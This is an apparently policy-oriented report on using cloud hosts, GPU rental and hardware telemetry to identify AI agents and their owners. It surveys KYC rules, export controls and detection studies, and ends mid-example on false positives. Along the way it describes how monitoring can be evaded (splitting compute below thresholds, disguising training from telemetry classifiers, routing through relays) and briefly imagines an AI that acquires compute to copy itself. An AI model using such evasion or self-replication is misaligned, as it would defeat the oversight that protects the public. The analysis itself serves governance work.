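# Cloud hosting, GPU rental and consumer hardware as enforcement points for AI agent identity

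## How an AI agent is hosted, and what an identity duty asks of a host

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as web requests or purchases, over many steps. The machine it runs on often belongs to someone other than the agent's user. The supplier, or host, may be a large cloud company, a small server firm or a private person who rents out a graphics card by the hour. Because hosts usually know who pays them, lawmakers and researchers have proposed giving them an identity duty, which is a legal or contractual obligation to establish and record who is responsible for an agent, or to label the agent itself.

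What an identity duty can achieve depends on which parts of the agent the host runs and how many steps it takes to trace an event on someone else's website to a name in the host's billing records.

### Harness, model and network connection

An agent needs a harness, a model and a network connection. The harness is ordinary software that runs the agent's loop. Suppose a user wants twenty second-hand laptops from private sellers. The harness sends the model a text containing that goal, a list of the available tools and a record of events so far. The model's reply names an action, such as messaging a particular seller. The harness sends the message, adds the seller's answer to the record and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the laptops are bought or the money runs out.

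*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this layer scaffolding and includes in it extra prompts, memory, planning and access to tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the model from the scaffolding. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that goes back to a "reasoning model" several times with fresh data, so "agent" there means the software around the model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts the model and the scaffolding together as the agent. A legal duty on "whoever hosts the agent" would therefore fall on different companies under the two definitions.

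The harness does little computing. It passes text back and forth and waits, so a cheap virtual server or an old laptop is enough. The model needs a more powerful machine, with enough fast memory to hold all its parameters, which usually means one with a graphics processor (GPU). Instead of running the model, the user can buy its output over an API, which lets one program call another company's service. The network connection may come with the server or from a home broadband or mobile company.

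Each of these parts can have a different supplier, and a user can run the harness and the model without one. A harness on a home laptop can call a model in another country. A person who owns a large enough workstation can run both the harness and the model on it and deal only with an internet provider. An agent can also use models from more than one supplier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who runs their own system that merges the outputs of two models from different companies, so that neither company can detect the combined system.

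The split also determines which companies are in contact with the outside world. When the agent places an order, the machine running the harness sends the request. A company that only runs the model receives text and returns text, and never connects to the shop's website. The company that rents out the harness's server carries the traffic to the shop but has no part in the agent's decisions.

### One agent in four arrangements

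*IDs for AI Systems* singles out financial transactions and contact with humans as the settings where identification seems most warranted. Chan and colleagues include contact with humans because an AI system that can persuade people to act for it has far more effect on the world. An agent that writes to strangers and buys goods operates in both settings, and a user could run it in at least four ways. In the table, an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and a decentralized inference network is a set of independently owned machines that run models for strangers, usually under a common protocol and for payment in tokens.

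| Arrangement | Harness | Model | Who may hold a customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small cloud server | Commercial model, called over an API | The cloud company and the model company |
| B | The same rented machine as the model, or any small computer | Open-weight model on a rented GPU | The cloud company or rental marketplace that supplied the GPU |
| C | Any small computer | Open-weight model on a decentralized inference network | Perhaps nobody on the model's side; a server firm if the user rents a machine for the harness |
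| D | Workstation at home | Open-weight model on the same workstation | The internet provider |

The research literature mostly uses a coarser division. *IDs for AI Systems* contrasts centralized deployment, in which a company runs AI systems for users, with decentralized deployment, in which users run them on their own or rented hardware. This puts B and D in the same class, although B has a hosting provider that could ask for identification and D does not. A belongs partly to each class, because a company runs the model and the user runs the harness.

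### From a person to an action

To identify the party behind an agent, an investigator has to trace an action on the internet to an agent instance, the instance to a workload on the host's machines, the workload to a customer account, and the account to a legal person (a human or a company). Linkage is the ability to follow this chain from the action to one workload and one account.

Suppose that, in arrangement A, a seller complains that a buyer's messages were fraudulent. The trading site has the time and IP address of the messages, and the address belongs to a cloud company. If the company has kept the right records, it can work out which virtual server held the address at that minute and which account paid for the server. If it also checked the customer's identity at sign-up, it has a name.

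This route does not identify the agent instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* defines an instance as the model and its supporting software set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory, and compares it to a running process on a computer. One rented server can hold forty instances. They are even harder to separate on the model's side because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a GPU may process calls from several instances in one batch. No piece of hardware therefore corresponds to the agent. If the account belongs to a business that runs agents for its clients, the cloud company can name the business, but only the business can say which client gave the instruction.

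Existing identifiers are too coarse to fill the gap. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, user accounts only separate one user's activity from another's, and API tokens usually stand for a user or a device and cannot follow an agent from one service to the next. IP addresses change, and several users may share one. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity, warns that static API keys "do not prove identity", since any person or program that has a key can use it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that keys in general do not guarantee who the operator is or that the agent's code is unaltered. According to NIST, many people give the agent their own password. The service then records a human customer, with no sign that an agent was involved.

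Some steps in completing the chain also have to be repeated more often than others. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national agent-identity layer in China in which each person proves their identity once. For each agent, the user then registers its cryptographic key and accepts a credential that ties the agent to them. Sub-agents that reach their tools through the same server as a parent agent inherit this link. A host that checks its customers carefully has therefore done only the one-time step, while linking has to be repeated for new agents, which are easy to create.

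### Knowing the customer, labelling the agent, tracing the action

Debates about agent identity often run together three obligations that call for different records and bind different companies.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. The provider verifies who its customer is and who controls that customer, normally before service begins. Most existing customer-identification law that affects hosts requires this kind of check. The check applies to the account and doesn't show whether the customer runs an agent, a web shop or a weather simulation.

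An agent presents a label to the other party when they make contact. The label can be as simple as an extra line in a web request. Some labels reveal only that an agent is involved, while others identify a particular agent. Chan and colleagues argue in *IDs for AI Systems* that a recipient can rely on a label only if it arrived unaltered, its stated author really issued it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the recipient trusts the author. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal fairly well with the first two conditions. The third is harder to ensure because an attacker can attach a genuine label to their own agent, and a user can lend theirs to someone else.

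A host that rents out bare machines cannot easily label requests, because the customer's harness composes them and the host would have to intercept and rewrite the traffic to add a label. The duty fits a company that also supplies the harness, such as a seller of finished agents. In arrangement D, only the user could fulfil it.

Tracing happens afterwards and depends on the records companies have kept, but the industry uses limited record-keeping as a selling point. *Visibility into AI Agents* noted in 2024 that cloud companies were offering some customers language models without logging inputs or outputs, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours.

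Any of these duties can succeed while the others fail. A host may have a copy of a customer's passport but no record of which server used which address last month. A correctly signed label may describe a piece of software without identifying its user. Tracing sometimes works without a label or a KYC check by the host, as when police ask an internet provider who was using an address. Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent makes scam phone calls through several sub-agents, and concede that investigators could do the tracing through internet providers and that IDs would mainly save them time.

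An identity duty does not require names to be public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* defines identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions, and leaves open who may look up the identity. The model is car registration, where everyone can see the plate but only people with access to the register can look up the owner's name. The paper also lists drawbacks, including leaks of personal data and the risk of deterring whistleblowers, and concludes that binding will not suit every use of agents.

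In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a rival approach that does not rely on hosts. It would let a website verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that this human has granted the permissions it is using. The user signs a credential stating this, and the agent presents it to the website. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols people already use to give one application access to another, and it is meant to work whether the AI runs at a vendor or on the user's own machine. For honest users in arrangement D, this looks like the better tool. But a swindler has no reason to sign and can let the agent pass for a human, so the scheme constrains swindlers only where websites can tell agents from people and turn away agents without a credential.

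### How hosts came into the picture

*Visibility into AI Agents*, a January 2024 paper led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Like other early proposals, it did not start from hosts. It focused mainly on deployers, the companies that run models or agents for users. Deployers can see an agent's inputs and outputs, and at the time the most capable models were available only through them.

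For users who download a model and run it themselves, Chan and colleagues suggested two substitutes. Websites and other services could refuse agents without identifiers. Compute providers, the companies that supply the hardware, could look for large deployments of agents and ask the customer for proof that the visibility measures were in place. The second idea drew on Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 proposal for a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for compute providers, which addressed frontier AI rather than agents.

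The 2024 argument for relying on compute providers was that large deployments use enough hardware to be noticed, and that businesses normally rent the hardware that runs their software. In arrangement A, the harness of a single laptop-buying agent is a tiny job among the cloud company's many others, and nothing in that argument implies that the company would notice it. A duty to identify every customer does not depend on spotting the agent, but it covers everyone who rents a server. Chan and colleagues warned that because a handful of companies dominate the market, monitoring their users would be close to monitoring much of society.

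The follow-up papers took a cautious approach to agents outside a deployer's control. *IDs for AI Systems*, from June 2024, recommended limited experiments and said services should stay open to systems without IDs. It left user-run agents to future work, but suggested that free, automatic certificates might help, modelled on those from Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that made encrypted websites the norm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raised the possibility of auditing cloud companies' policies on which agents they run, but added that this could be ineffective if many users modify and deploy their own agents.

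Government bodies took up the subject in 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February, included research on agent security and identity in one of the initiative's three pillars. In their concept paper, published the same month, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how that could be enforced. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In August the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents and acknowledged that the government had no unified system for establishing their identity across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). NIST published another post, Booth's *Design Tenets for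 Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October.

*Back to the Future* comes closest to addressing the role of hosts. In it, NIST says that the infrastructure an agent runs on greatly affects how others can identify it. The post says many in the field expect cloud deployments to offer stronger security services, but that local agents will persist, and that a local agent working under its user's own account can impersonate that user. The remedies are meant for organisations that want to control their own agents. The concept paper says its first effort covers agents inside enterprises and excludes "external agents from untrusted sources". In all four arrangements, the laptop-buying agent is such an external agent to a stranger who receives its messages.

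## Laws that make cloud providers identify their customers

Lawmakers wrote the rules on who may rent a server without AI agents in mind. The American rules and proposals respond to foreign hackers who use American machines and to Chinese companies that want American chips. Their method comes from banking, and they focus on very large or foreign customers.

### The banking model

An American bank must identify its customers, find out who owns or controls them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. In 2023 cloud companies had no comparable duty to verify a customer before renting out advanced AI hardware. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government impose one.

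The company that rents out the chips, usually a large cloud company, would check its customers' identities. Egan and Heim leave open whether technology companies that use their own chips should keep similar records. The Department of Commerce would design the scheme with the industry and enforce it.

Egan and Heim propose that the duty begin at a threshold measured in total arithmetic operations. A provider can work out this total without access to the customer's code or data, because it bills by the chip-hour and can multiply the hours by the chip's speed. Egan and Heim suggest an initial threshold of roughly the amount of computing that went into GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. Only a handful of models had used that much. The government would review the threshold regularly, and providers would track each customer's running total so that the checks began before the customer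 crossed it.

A company approaching the threshold would supply its registration documents and the names of its directors. It would also give the dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers of key staff and beneficial owners (people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it), and explain in general terms what it wanted the computing for. The provider would check this information against government registries and then monitor usage. Monitoring might show, for instance, that a customer who had said it would only run finished models appeared to be training a new one.

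The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs that include being on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions), strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

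Some customers will probably evade the checks, as bank customers have done. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people began to split their payments across days and accounts, which is called structuring. An AI developer could split a training run in the same way. Providers would then have to recognise one customer posing as several, and share information with their competitors, which US antitrust law may restrict.

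Egan and Heim designed the scheme for the development of models and set aside inference, the running of a finished model. An agent that messages people about second-hand laptops only needs inference, so the scheme doesn't cover it. Egan and Heim also reject a threshold low enough to cover all AI models, because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. In a footnote, they imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires computing power to copy itself, and they want providers to make sure that whoever obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity. But such a program could rent many small machines, each far below the threshold.

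### Commerce's 2024 proposal

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) set no minimum amount of computing for its requirements to apply. It carried out parts of two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021, and the White House (2021) presented it to Congress as a measure against malicious cyber activity that uses American cloud infrastructure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the broad AI order of October 2023, added a concern about foreign customers who train powerful models.

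The proposal applied to American sellers of infrastructure as a service, meaning processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. The definition included virtual private servers, whole machines rented to one customer, and free trials. It therefore covered both a cheap cloud server running a harness and a GPU rented from an American company. It probably would not have covered a company that sells only a model's output over an API, since customers cannot install software on that company's machines.

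Each provider had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. The provider first had to establish whether the customer and every beneficial owner were US persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the country. If they all were, the rest of the rule did not apply to the account. The provider could not just take the customer's word for this, so it would have had to ask every customer for some identification to exempt those who were US persons.

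From a foreign customer, the provider had to obtain:

- the legal name and street address of the customer and of any foreign beneficial owner, and the places from which the customer would use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a credit card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the IP addresses from which the customer reached or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

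The provider had to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both. Its program had to state when, if doubts remained, the provider would refuse to open an account, restrict or monitor it during further checks, or close it. The provider had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

Foreign resellers could have undermined these requirements, because they can rent servers from an American provider and sublet them to customers the provider never deals with. The proposal therefore made the American provider responsible for ensuring that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programs. A pure reseller could adopt the original provider's program by agreement.

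A separate section would have required providers to tell Commerce when they knew that a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. Commerce left the exact technical conditions to later notices. It could also exempt a provider from the identification rules if the provider had an adequate program against abuse of its services. It could restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign persons or jurisdictions.

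Suppose the laptop buyer lives in Lisbon and runs his agent on a small server from an American company. Under the proposal, the company would have had his name, address and card number. If he lived in Ohio, the company would only have had to satisfy itself that he was a US person.

Even for the man in Lisbon, the minimum records in Commerce's proposal would not show an investigator which customer held a server's IP address. They include the IP addresses from which he logs in to his account, but a seller's complaint would contain the address of his server, because the server sends the messages. The provider may well know anyway which customer held that address last month.

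Commerce had not made the rule final by March 2025, when AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, listed it as proposed. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports, on his first day back in office. His own 2021 order, the legal basis for identifying foreign cloud customers, remained in place. The remote access rules that Commerce issued in 2026 amend the export regulations instead.

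### Export controls on rented chips

US export controls did not originally cover rented computing. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a third country even if shipping them to China required a licence.

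Members of Congress wanted to close this gap by statute. Egan and Heim describe a July 2023 bill that would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. They opposed a blanket ban because it might drive customers away from American cloud companies and encourage China to concentrate on its own technology. They also pointed out that a provider can cut off rented computing at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after export. The Remote Access Security Act, a later bill that would extend export-control law to remote access, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and went to the Senate.

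That same month, Commerce attached customer checks to chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips eligible for case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must describe the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any intended remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, including companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. If the buyer runs a cloud service, further conditions restrict who may receive models trained on the chips.

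A Chinese cloud company that buys these chips therefore has to check its own customers to satisfy a foreign government. The list names the customers who will rent the chips but not the programs they will run, and a customer with a thousand agents has a single entry.

A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the text calls AI "Super Intelligence". According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

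The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered. An exporter of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data center will use them to supply such customers with a "significant" volume of computing. If a data center takes on such customers only after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence.

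Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. The total can come from a single data center or from several "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the threshold by dividing a large customer's computing among several sites. The definition does not obviously cover a customer that rents slightly less than the limit from each of two unrelated companies.

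Data centers that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social networks.

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls robust due diligence on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries. For data centers this resembles KYC, since they have to look behind the company that signs the contract. But the aim is to find out whether the customer is ultimately owned from a listed country, and a provider that can rule this out has met that aim even if it knows little else about the customer.

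### How large the threshold is

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Companies commonly install eight of these chips in a server. Such a server has about 1 percent of the threshold's TPP and can run a large open-weight model for many agents at once.

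| Rented hardware | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small server for a harness, without an AI chip | None that counts | 0% |
| One H100 | 15,800 | 0.13% |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,400 | 1.05% |
| About 760 H100s | 12,000,000 | 100% |

BIS intended the rule to cover running advanced models as well as training them, so it is broader in this respect than Egan and Heim's scheme. At this scale, however, "running" means something like a commercial service with very many users. A Chinese company could rent ninety of the eight-chip servers, run agents on all of them and still be below the limit.

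The threshold also differs in kind from the one Egan and Heim proposed, because TPP measures how fast the chips can work, while theirs would count all the operations a customer performs over time. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At full rated speed, 760 H100s would need about ten months to perform that many, and one eight-chip server would need eighty years. Real training runs would take considerably longer because they fall well short of the rated speed. Counting operations over time would therefore not cover the operator of a few agents either.

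If BIS lowered the limit to a single eight-chip server and dropped the headquarters test, the rule would apply to many ordinary businesses that run their own models, and providers would face the flood of information that Egan and Heim wanted to avoid. The rule would still not cover the harness, which needs no AI chip, so the machine that contacts the outside world may have no chips that an export rule counts.

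A headquarters test makes sense in a rule about competition between states, but it is a poor guide to who might misuse an agent. It would miss a fraudster in Ohio with no Chinese parent company, and it can't be applied to private individuals, who have no headquarters. The 2024 proposal was much closer to a rule for agents because it covered individuals and small servers. It covered only foreign customers because it was based on emergency powers against foreign hackers. A legislature that wanted to identify whoever rents the machine behind an agent could start from that text, drop the exemption for US persons and require providers to record which customer's server held which address. How much a provider could learn about the agent itself is a technical question.

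### Microsoft's two requests

In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a white paper dated 8 December, Microsoft asks for customer checks and identities for agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027. The law would also let the government halt the release of a model it considers too dangerous.

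The white paper proposes that providers identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or elevated access to high-risk capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access. Providers would also watch for later signs of a hijacked account, evasion or serious misuse. Smith's accompanying blog post models the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and includes intermediaries in them, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). The proposal is close to Egan and Heim's, but its checks can also depend on what a model can do, so a customer may need to identify itself for access to a dangerous capability even if it uses little compute.

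According to the white paper's executive summary, every agent should have its own identity, an "accountable owner", a stated purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Safeguards outside the model would enforce these limits and keep records that others can verify. Smith compares agents to insider risks, the security term for threats from an organisation's own staff.

The two requests overlap when a large organisation runs agents on a large amount of rented computing. Suppose a bank does this. Its cloud provider has verified the bank's identity, and the bank keeps a register of which employee answers for each agent. An investigator looking into a suspicious payment can trace the agent's identity to the bank, which can name the employee.

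They do not overlap in the case of the laptop buyer. He rents a small server and uses an ordinary model, which is neither frontier-scale computing nor a high-risk capability, so no provider has to check his identity. His agent should still have an accountable owner, like every other agent. But he would enter the owner's name himself and nobody would have to check that it was his, so identifying agents below the frontier depends on people declaring ownership truthfully.

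This matters less for keeping agents under human control, which is the summary's concern when it discusses them. A company that fears its own agents may exceed their permissions has good reason to label them truthfully. But addressing fraud by strangers would require linking an agent's identity to a verified customer. Microsoft could close the gap by asking for customer checks on all rented servers. However, KBY Technologies reports that Smith does not want the rules to burden smaller companies or open-weight models below the frontier, and a private person's agent may well rely on both.

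Microsoft's proposal may not become law. KBY Technologies cites press reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and that a bipartisan bill would probably face a veto.

### Cost, privacy and competition

Customer checks can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. But they argue that a compute scheme would affect only a small number of customers at a small number of rich providers. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a company with that budget can afford the paperwork.

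This is convincing for frontier training, but it depends on the high threshold. A rule for agents would have to cover people who pay a few dollars a month for a server, many of whom would not be running an agent. For some of these customers, an identity check could cost the provider more than it earns from them.

Bank reporting also gives reason to doubt that a rule will have much effect without enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, both reports and customers' attempts to evade reporting increased sharply.

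Egan and Heim argue that their scheme raises few new privacy concerns because companies already give their ownership details to banks, and providers already know how many chips each customer uses. But a provider can't easily verify what a customer claims to be doing. Training and inference can both take a lot of computing, and some providers sell confidential computing, which uses hardware encryption to prevent even the host from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest that providers look at the type of chip cluster and how its chips are networked, since these tend to differ with the purpose. That may help providers tell a training run from a chatbot service, but not whether a small server contains an agent.

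The 2024 proposal would have intruded further, because it covered private individuals. A foreign student with a free trial account would have had to give a home address, and the provider would have kept a history of the student's log-ins. The proposal required safeguards such as encryption and restricted sharing the records with third parties. Those safeguards would have reduced the danger of a leak, but the provider would still have held identity data that it did not otherwise need. If a rule covered every renter, this would probably be a stronger objection than the cost, since most people in the records would never come under suspicion.

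Large providers can also spread the cost of checks over more customers than small ones can, so a request for regulation from Microsoft invites suspicion. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks it "looks more like pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft's answer is to have large providers share their checking tools with small ones, and to spare smaller companies. The 2024 proposal likewise let each provider fit its program to its size. Shared tools would lower the cost without weakening the checks. Exemptions are riskier, because a customer who wants to stay anonymous can move to an exempt provider, perhaps a marketplace where private owners rent out their machines.

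Customers can move to providers abroad just as easily, so Egan and Heim want the United States to persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes. Microsoft asks governments to agree on a common minimum for verifying customers and beneficial owners, monitoring them and keeping records.

### China and the European Union

China's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, requires companies that provide cloud services or server hosting to obtain a customer's real identity and refuse service to anyone who withholds it. American proposals have avoided this kind of duty. The Chinese law sets no minimum amount of computing and does not exempt citizens, so it applies even to a small server running an agent harness. It identifies only the customer, but the Chinese agent-identity layer described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* would also tie each agent's cryptographic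 key to a person.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, requires domain-name registries and the companies that sell domain names to collect and verify registrants' names and contact details. They must answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. This can help identify the person behind a fraudulent web shop, but an agent that writes to sellers on someone else's trading site does not need a domain name.

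## What a cloud host can see of an agent on its machines

Suppose the cloud company in arrangement A has checked the laptop buyer's passport before renting him a server, but nobody has told it that he runs an agent. To enforce a rule about agents, the company would have to recognise his agent among millions of other workloads (the programs customers run on its machines). To answer a seller's complaint, it would have to link particular messages to his server. For both tasks, it would have to rely mainly on records it keeps for billing and maintenance.

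### Records that hosts already keep

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these records could help governments oversee the largest AI projects. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with providers. The last column of the table applies its findings to agents.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do hosts collect it? | Use in finding an agent |
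|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card number, log-in addresses | Yes | Shows who pays, unless the details are false |
| Billing data | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes | Shows whether the customer rents a GPU |
| Cluster data | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Shows the size and rhythm of large jobs |
| Machine data | Load on the GPU's cores and memory | Some do | May show that a model is running |
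| Contents | Code and data | No | Would show the agent itself |

Providers design their services so that they normally cannot keep or inspect customers' code or data. This also limits what they can switch off. Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible for a provider to close a customer's account, but not to cut off one misbehaving model, since the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to find it.

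Their scheme was meant for frontier AI and relied mostly on its size. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to stand out because it kept tens of thousands of AI chips under a steady load and communicated little with the internet. A provider could therefore examine only the few customers with enough hardware. An agent's harness, like most programs on small servers, uses little hardware, runs under an intermittent load and communicates often with the internet.

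### A harness on a small server

In arrangement A the server has no GPU, so the host has no GPU readings to examine. The host can record each connection's time, volume and destination, but encryption hides the text, and only the model company can read the prompts. For the laptop buyer, the record might show a few kilobytes going to the model company, a short reply, a connection to the trading site and then nothing until a seller answers.

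The model company's address is the best clue in this record, but many ordinary programs contact the same address. A shop, for example, may use a model to translate product descriptions without letting the model choose any actions. An agent can also avoid contacting the model company directly by going through an aggregator, which resells many companies' models over one API, or a relay, which forwards requests under an unrelated name.

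Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested how well such clues identify agents on Windows office computers. Their software runs inside the machine, where it can see individual programs. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service. On one workstation, they ran 12 artificial agents, some twins and a set of ordinary programs, and repeated the test five times. Two detection rules based only on behaviour, such as holding a connection open while running commands, flagged every twin.

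Canale and Soulis's own detector flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. It compared programs' network connections with a list of 184 entries for AI services, and it checked installed software and settings. When a model company shared a delivery network with unrelated businesses, the detector could identify the company only while Windows still had the looked-up name cached, which was one to five minutes. It detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three.

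A cloud host usually has less information than this detector because it doesn't run software inside the customer's server. It cannot see which program opened a connection or whether a model's reply led to a command. But it carries all the server's traffic, and it can see the server's name lookups if the customer uses its lookup service.

Encrypted traffic can reveal more than its destination, because the size, direction and timing of the packets remain visible. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten language models and 2,838 runs of several agents working together on a task. From the packets alone, their classifier identified the model with an average accuracy of 97.7 percent across the models, and the kind of task the agents were working on with up to 90.7 percent. One of the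 ten kinds of task was bargaining, which is close to what the laptop buyer's agent does.

These results don't show that a host could find the agent, because Pouryousef and colleagues didn't measure how well an observer can separate agents from ordinary programs. Every recording in the test came from a language model and belonged to a category in the training data, so traffic from a weather app would also have received one of the ten task labels. The researchers also assumed that the observer knew where each run began and ended, but on a real server the agent's traffic mixes with traffic from updates, backups and the customer's other programs. They point out that earlier methods for recognising websites from encrypted traffic did not always work as well outside the laboratory.

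If such methods did work on live traffic, hosts would have a privacy problem. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an attack in which an eavesdropper could recognise particular agents from their encrypted traffic with a user, then infer private facts about the user from the agents they rely on over time. A host that monitored its customers in the same way would learn the same facts about them, including the great majority who had done nothing wrong.

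### A model on a rented GPU

A large cloud company can learn more in arrangement B, where the customer rents a GPU and runs an open-weight model on it. Nvidia's chips can report measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use without slowing down. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished model training from all other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

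It works because training needs extra computation. A model answering questions processes the text once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on the same amount of text uses about three times as much energy. A customer can disguise training by mixing it with other work, but this slows the training down. Some disguises still worked fairly well. When Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study an earlier version of the classifier, the improved version detected between 43 and 87 percent of the runs that used a disguise missing from its training data.

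However, an agent normally needs only inference, which this classifier groups with video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy from electrical current alone. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while running 17 open-weight models and 25 programs unrelated to AI.

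With either method, a host could probably tell that the laptop buyer's GPU is running a model. It could not tell whether the model is writing to sellers or helping a child with homework, because the chip does much the same arithmetic for both. An agent might leave a faint pattern, since its harness sends the model a growing record and then waits for a reply, but a customer-service chatbot also handles growing conversations with pauses. None of these studies tried to distinguish agents from chatbots.

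Cloud companies use virtualization to divide hardware among several customers. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), this hides the low-level readings and prevents a host from attributing the computing to a particular user. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes from a model of a data center that an outside power meter can detect synchronous training, in which many chips work in step. Such a meter doesn't help with agents, because one agent's model doesn't produce the signal that this kind of training does.

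### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good agent classifier would struggle because unidentified agents may be rare among a host's workloads. For example, a host might have 10 million workloads, of which 1,000 are unidentified agents. Its classifier might detect 95 percent of these agents and wrongly flag 1 percent of everything else.

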